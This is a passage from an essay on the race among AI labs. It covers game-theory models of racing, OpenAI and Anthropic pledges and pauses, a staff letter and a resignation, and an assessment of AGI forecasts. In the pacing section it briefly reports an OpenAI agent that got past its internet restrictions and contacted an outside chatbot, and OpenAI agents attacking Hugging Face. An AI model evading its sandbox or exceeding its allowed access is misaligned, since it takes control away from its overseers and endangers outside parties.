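|---|---|---|
| This lab slows | 5% | 30% |
| This lab races | 15% | 25% |

This lab should slow if its rival slows, because 5% is better than 15%, and race if its rival races, because 25% is better than 30%. It considers itself more careful than its rival, so it would rather have some chance of finishing first than leave AGI to the other lab.

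The decision depends on trust. If q is the probability that the rival slows, the expected chances of catastrophe, in percent, are

slow = 30 − 25q

race = 25 − 10q

The two are equal when q is one third, so a lab that thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to slow should slow as well. If both labs reason this way, they can settle into slowing together at 5% or racing together at 25%. Once both are racing, neither can do better by slowing alone.

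In this example, the two labs disagree about the chance of the same catastrophe. When only one lab races, that lab puts the risk at 15% and the other puts it at 30%. If both accepted the average, 22.5%, each would do better to slow down whatever the other did. Each lab has a reason to race only because it believes it is the safer one.

A large prize for winning makes cooperation harder. Suppose a lab values winning as much as it would value cutting the risk of catastrophe by w percentage points, and that two labs moving at the same speed are equally likely to win. Racing then raises a lab's chance of winning by half, either from 50% to 100% or from zero to 50%, so it is worth an extra w/2 points. The lab now slows only if

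q > (5 + w/2) / 15

If the prize is worth 10 points, a lab will slow only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If the prize is worth more than 20, the lab will race even if it is certain that the rival will slow. Both labs then race at a 25% risk, with the same even chance of winning that they would have had at a 5% risk if both had slowed. The prize need not be money. A lab has the same incentive if it fears what a rival or a foreign government would do with AGI.

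*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model of an AI race to show that knowing more about each other's progress can make labs less safe. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is one minus that team's safety level.

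In a simple model of a race between two teams, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can be only as high as its lead. A lead of 0.1 permits a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. The average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. They don't reduce their precautions when the race is close because they don't know that it is close.

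The teams in this model can't make agreements, though real companies might. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about publishing each lab's progress. It would be safer to have inspectors who can confirm that a lab is keeping its promises without telling its rivals how close behind they are.

### Promises and conduct

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to end such a race if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first. It would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

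Some forecasts now come near that trigger. For example, Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028, though he was describing the whole field and not only Anthropic. But OpenAI and Anthropic have kept competing. OpenAI decides whether another project is careful enough and whether that project is ahead, so it would be hard to prove that OpenAI has broken its promise, and the promise gives a rival little reason to slow down.

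Anthropic's best-known pledge was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. It removed the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In the two-lab example, the change makes sense for a lab that expects its rival to race. But Anthropic also gave up some influence over its rival, because a firm promise to slow would make slowing the rival's best choice too when the prize is small. With a large prize, the same promise would let the rival win. Anthropic's decision suggests that it thought the large-prize case was closer to the truth, or at least that it didn't want to rely on the prize being small.

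### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" to deliberately pace automated AI development.

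The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many could sign. A person could support developing the ability to slow down without agreeing on when to use it or how likely extinction is.

The site listed 1,171 signatories at one count, and Fortune (2026) later reported more than 1,300. According to Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026), the signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours.

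Their individual comments varied more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is caught in a deadly race toward an intelligence explosion and that nobody is willing to stop alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reports that Ilya Sutskever warned that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

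The letter is strong evidence that the people running the race also fear it. The letter put less pressure on them than a staff letter usually would, because several of them had signed it.

Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies made these limited pauses while they repaired their own controls, and neither pause depended on what the other company did.

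### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, and he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that his post had more than 150 million views within two days.

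His colleagues had already heard what he said publicly. In an internal message quoted by The Straits Times, one Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and added that this was a good thing. Workers at several companies urged their executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. Others spoke in public for the first time, including Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that companies needed to slow down.

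Outsiders had seen warnings like Coxon's before. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety at frontier labs since 2023. This one differed partly because senior people still at the labs agreed with Coxon immediately, and because the Hugging Face attack had given the public a concrete example.

Forlini mainly criticizes Coxon for being vague, since Coxon named no dangerous project, published no internal emails and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and thought general fear would produce bad policy. Forlini accepts that Coxon's lack of detail may have made it easier for others to speak, since they wouldn't feel they had to prove anything either.

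Coxon mainly asked other researchers whether they should keep quiet because AI is "happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. This directly challenges the builders' case, because people who all make that excuse can together create the race that each considers inevitable.

Some of them had begun to organise. On 10 September, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold their companies to their safety commitments. She told people who were thinking of leaving to also consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

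### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He said two things had changed his mind about speed: the Hugging Face attack and the growing role of AI in building its successors. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm that they have. It does not require companies to halt training.

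Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States to try to coordinate with China. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

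Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk doubted that research would slow but thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a lab can use a model for research without releasing it.

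Competition law was one obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Two people with knowledge of the matter told The New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble. Politics was another obstacle. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back.

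ChinaTalk's analysis weakens Trump's objection. If American labs held each new model back for six more months, Chinese labs would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might not change much. Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. The analysis depends on how much China gains by following American labs, which is hard to measure from outside.

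On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Eight weeks after that pause, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The pauses set OpenAI back, but the company itself decided when it had done enough to end them.

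Governments took two small steps, neither of which limits how fast anyone may develop AI. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to Amodei, encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei published the second essay. He revealed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

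UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller research projects continue, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

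Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the announced delay, because nobody else saw the original date. It also points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay on 26 October, listing it as a business risk in its share prospectus. That makes the announcement less impressive but the delay more believable, since a company can face legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus. Embedded evaluators could also confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

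Under another new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. If the company trains such a model every two months, the newest one will be unavailable for this research about a quarter of the time, and researchers can use the previous one meanwhile. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. At the same rate of development, each model would be out of date before its makers could use it to build the next, so the longer wait would slow recursive self-improvement far more than Anthropic's rule.

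His proposed law would also let a regulator block a model that is too dangerous to release. This is a large change from the voluntary coordination of September, and it fits the two-lab example better because neither lab has to trust the other if the law binds both.

OpenAI answered within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had also suggested tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it covers only pre-training, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable through reinforcement learning.

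Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI now allows at least some form of embedded evaluation. By early December, both companies had accepted outside observers and said they favoured limits. They had not agreed on what to limit, and no American law required either to slow down.

### Leaving or staying

A lab can usually replace one researcher, so a single departure does little to slow it directly. But the effect on safety depends on the researcher's job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he gave up little direct influence over safety by leaving. If Evan Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose the head of its alignment research and might replace him with someone less worried about AGI.

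People who stay can see unreleased models and argue with executives before a decision. They can also threaten to leave together, which would be much harder for a company to cope with than a single departure. But this leverage works only if management believes they might go, and it tends to weaken as people get used to each new compromise. Someone who has stayed through five compromises may find it hard to explain why the sixth is different. A person who leaves can speak more freely but soon knows less, because the models change within months.

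Pay makes the choice to stay or leave harder to judge, both for outsiders and for the researchers themselves. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He gave up this equity shortly before the company went public, so it is hard to accuse him of acting for money, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Someone who has earned shares for several years may be freer to leave than a new employee, but has also had longer to get used to the income.

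Confidentiality terms can keep even former employees quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain common, and a researcher who publishes internal emails can expect a lawsuit. This partly answers the complaint that Coxon offered no documents, though he could still have been more specific about what he wanted the labs to change.

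The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice while working on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, and historians generally describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. The United States tested the bomb seven months later.

Rotblat's reason for building the bomb depended on what his rival was doing, so he could tell when that reason no longer applied. AI researchers who give the same reason have no similar point at which to stop, because their rivals are clearly still trying to build AGI. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it.

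Rotblat also left quietly. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure gave none of them a reason to reconsider staying. His influence came later, through decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

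## How far should outsiders trust the researchers' alarm?

Outsiders have good reason to believe that most of these researchers are sincere, but less reason to believe their predictions of when AGI will arrive. Critics point out that AI forecasters have often been wrong, that they mostly listen to each other and that some of them profit from fear. Others compare the belief that AGI is near to a religion. Some of these objections are much stronger than others, and several also apply to confident sceptics.

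### The record of past forecasts

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, was an early optimist. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a 1957 talk in which he said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". In *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Shah and colleagues date the prediction to 1960. Either way, the deadline passed more than forty years ago.

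In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They counted 62 of these as expert predictions. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years, but 21 of the 62 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date in that range makes a researcher's work sound important, but the researcher may well have retired before the prediction can be checked.

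Armstrong and Sotala also explain why experts might be bad at predicting AGI. People develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts AGI gets no such feedback. Progress that needs only money and hard work is fairly predictable, but a new insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is not.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like other people's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that their data had no column for who was an expert, and that they had apparently used one recording how each person reached a prediction. As a result, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and forecasters still disagree widely in the corrected data. But Shah and colleagues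 repeated the faulty finding in 2025, as did Sarma and colleagues in 2026.

Published predictions may also make it seem that researchers expected breakthroughs sooner than most did, because people who expect a breakthrough soon have more reason to announce it. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists is a more recent failure. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Hinton later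 told The New York Times that he had meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to a copy of the article posted by Raj.

He had treated one task as the whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and perform procedures. AI has made scans cheaper and faster, which has helped increase the number radiologists have to read. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, also pays only if a licensed physician does the final reading. But this offers limited reassurance about AGI, which by definition could do most of the other intellectual tasks too. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the reassuring lesson holds as long as AI doesn't become AGI.

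The mistake also did harm. A doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and the United States now has a severe shortage of radiologists.

### Forecasts that were too slow

More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of a set of very hard programming problems the best model would solve. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is smaller than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

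Other results also suggest that forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks, and by mid-2025 it could score 38 of the shorter-term questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Ten months later, OpenAI announced a proof for one of those problems, Navier–Stokes.

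These misses are good evidence that many experts underestimate AI on well-defined problems. They don't show that the labs' leaders are right about AGI, because a system can beat every forecast on a benchmark and still be unable to do most jobs. The panel's forecasts were mostly far more cautious than the leaders' warnings, and the truth could lie between them.

The AI Futures Project estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in its own *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, progress that takes two years in the scenario would take about three. The group had expected a score of 85% on a standard programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

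Forecasters can be generous when they grade themselves, and the result here depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. Time horizons grew at the pace the group had meant to predict, but at only 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error. Still, the group went back and published a score below 100%, which few forecasters do.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. An outside assessment, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still undecided.

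The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a great deal. *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Eleven months later, the group expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. It is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but a date that can move by years within twelve months should have an error bar of several years.

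### Selection and shared opinion

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 young researchers expect it soon, and that half of them join a frontier lab or a safety group, while only 5% of the other 900 do. The field then has 50 people who expect AGI soon and 45 who don't. Self-selection alone has produced a majority who expect AGI soon, even though 90% of the original 1,000 researchers don't.

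Some old data fit this pattern. Armstrong sorted the predictions in his dataset into better groups for Grace's article. Of the predictions from people working specifically on AGI, 54% put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. He called the data "incredibly sparse". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a survey of senior researchers honoured as Fellows of the main American AI society. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, and a quarter answered "never". Nearly ten years later, those who ruled out an early arrival still look right.

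Selection is a reason to ignore how many researchers are alarmed, but it gives little reason to doubt their arguments. Most people who study volcanoes probably found eruptions interesting before they started, and that doesn't make their measurements wrong. People can also change their minds after entering a field. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that some observers who had been more sceptical of the warnings had partly come to accept them.

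The magazine also describes a small social world. Paul Christiano, whose forecast drew much attention that month, is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo both appear in the acknowledgements of Sarma and colleagues' report for RAND and of Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Asking well-informed people for comments is good practice, and RAND also thanked the sceptic Arvind Narayanan. But if the same few people review everything, a mistake they share can go unnoticed. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared networks and incentives can produce correlated errors.

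Agreement among researchers on a stage can mislead in the same way. Gans, who was in the room when Hinton made his remark about radiologists, recalls that Hinton was sitting with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and that neither objected.

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates after reading METR's report on Anthropic. Agreement among forecasters adds little evidence when they all rely on the same report. Suppose ten forecasters use a report that is off by about two years, and each also makes an independent error of about one year. Averaging their forecasts nearly removes the independent errors, but the result is still off by about two years because every forecast includes the report's error.

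Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent forecasts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of forecasts and r is the correlation between their errors. In the example r is 0.8, because the shared error accounts for four fifths of the variance (2² out of 2² + 1²). Ten forecasts are therefore about as informative as 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would be only as informative as 1.25.

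The correlation in the real case is unknown. The forecasters had evidence besides the METR report, and Mowshowitz read the same report and stayed below 50% for 2027. An outsider should still spend more time on the report than on counting the people who cite it. The same applies to sceptics, many of whom cited OpenAI's finding, published two weeks later, that its own models' progress had sped up only a little. Ten articles based on that finding are also close to one piece of evidence.

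### Who gains from the warnings?

Critics have often dismissed the warnings as advertising. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Ghaffary reports two other suspicions, that executives want to look like the best stewards of the technology and that they want regulation that favours large companies. If every developer had to pay $50 million a year for outside audits, for example, a company with revenue in the tens of billions could easily afford this, but a start-up might close.

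A warning is stronger evidence of what the speaker believes when the speaker has to give something up to make it. Suppose an executive would issue a warning 80% of the time if he believed it and, because it is good publicity, 60% of the time if he didn't. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that he believed the warning should raise that to only 57% after hearing it. Suppose a researcher has to give up valuable shares to speak freely, and would issue the warning 10% of the time if she believed it and 1% of the time if she didn't. A listener who started at 50% should then move to 91%.

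The numbers are invented, but they show why Jacob Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's essay. More than a thousand lab employees have also signed a call for the ability to slow down, even though a slowdown could lower the value of their shares. The companies' delays are stronger evidence than the essay but weaker than the resignation. OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic postponed training its next one, steps that a pure marketing campaign would hardly require. But each company chose the length of its delay, and a short one may harm it less than another public accident.

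People can also have a commercial interest in playing down the alarm. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, argues that people who predicted the end of radiology confused a task with a job. He may be right, but he would lose a lot if governments restricted AI. Groups that warn of extinction raise money from people who fear it, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright. If outsiders ignored everyone with an interest, they would have few informed people left to listen to.

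A sincere forecast can also be inaccurate. Hinton had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about radiologists, and he was still wrong. When researchers give warnings that harm their own interests, this is mostly evidence that they are sincere, and they may still have misjudged the evidence about AI.

### Is it a religion or a conspiracy theory?

In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular writing about AI with Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. Writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil expected a flawed world to give way to a better one, in which people would leave their mortal bodies behind. Fear of extinction fits the other half of the pattern, in which a catastrophe comes that a small group foresaw.

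One testable version of this idea is that believers treat AI as a substitute for heaven, and so might predict that it will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala checked 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory fits poorly. It also fits current forecasts poorly, since a healthy 35-year-old who expects superintelligence in 2027 expects it decades before they are likely to die.

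Will Douglas Heaven's 2025 feature for *MIT Technology Review* compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He argues that the idea is vague enough to survive any failed prediction, and that believers think they have seen a truth that other people miss. The first point is a fair criticism of anyone who changes a predicted date without explaining what went wrong, but it is less fair to forecasters who publish their methods and assess their own errors. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

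The prediction could resemble religion perfectly and still be true. People have feared fire from the sky since ancient times, and astronomers still have good reasons to track asteroids. If a person would have expected the end of the world whatever the data showed, her certainty alone gives nobody else a reason to expect it. But her measurements and arguments might still be good, and outsiders can check them without knowing her motives.

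### What insiders can see

Lab employees use models months before release and can see how much of their company's research those models do. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence about AI's role in AI research would be internal productivity figures and records of code changes, which the labs hold. So when people inside several companies become frightened at about the same time, it is reasonable to suspect that they have seen evidence outsiders haven't.

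But people who use a tool all day can misjudge it, like the programmers who thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Companies also control what outsiders learn. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced results for its o3 model.

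METR's investigation at Anthropic was supposed to help with this, but METR depends on the company for access. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners, but METR is much less independent than they are because, according to Mother Jones, no law yet guarantees its access. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR says its updated policy would require that person to step aside. METR takes no money from the labs, and none of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time, but it has acknowledged that some staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies.

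None of this shows that METR slanted its findings. Its conclusion was awkward for Anthropic because it strengthened the case for regulation, but it was also flattering, because investors like a company that is improving its product twice as fast. Anthropic listed its shares two weeks later.

Redaction does more damage than these ties, because it stops other people from finding honest mistakes. Grace could find the error in Armstrong and Sotala's analysis because they had published their data. After readers noticed that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misdescribed a survey question, the institute revised the report. If METR made a similar mistake in the pages Anthropic removed, no outsider can find it. Even Cotra, who is among the most worried, told readers that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

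Outsiders could check the Riemann proof within a day because they had the code, but they have no similar way to check a claim about the speed of secret research. They can give such a claim some weight, particularly when the insider has a good record, but less than if the data were attached.

### How to test a warning

A useful warning includes a date, a named milestone, a probability and published evidence. The table shows which of these appear in four of the warnings discussed so far.

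| Warning | Date | Milestone | Probability | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Five years, ten at most | AI better than radiologists, though he didn't separate reading scans from the whole job | "Completely obvious" | Early successes in image recognition |
| Coxon, September 2026 | End of the decade | AI kills everyone | None ("could") | None |
| Christiano, November 2026, in Mother Jones | Six months | A disaster that kills very large numbers, or the overthrow of the government | "A reasonable chance" | Public lectures, which cite the redacted METR report |
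| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Before 2028 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% | Methods published, but key data redacted |

The milestone that a forecast predicts needs the most careful reading. Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean by a timeline, including the first system with a given ability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. These could be years apart. If Hinton had said that AI would match radiologists at finding tumours on a particular kind of scan, people could have checked his claim without waiting to see whether the profession disappeared.

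Others can score a forecast if it gives a probability instead of a phrase like "a reasonable chance." One common method, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. If AGI doesn't arrive in any of five years, someone who gave it a 90% chance each year averages 0.81, while someone who gave it 20% averages 0.04. A single forecast proves little, but a few dozen are enough to tell careful forecasters from excitable ones.

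Nobody can check a prediction of extinction in time to use the result, so forecasters should also predict smaller steps along the way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts for one such step, AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expects this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. Anyone who predicts superintelligence in 2027 should expect this step even sooner and can give a date for it.

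A warning that fails these tests may still be true, especially if the researcher is bound by a confidentiality agreement. The tests are fairer to companies, which can release their own data. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but asked for a more precise definition and for intermediate predictions. That date is now months away, and without a precise definition Anthropic and its critics may disagree about whether the prediction came true.
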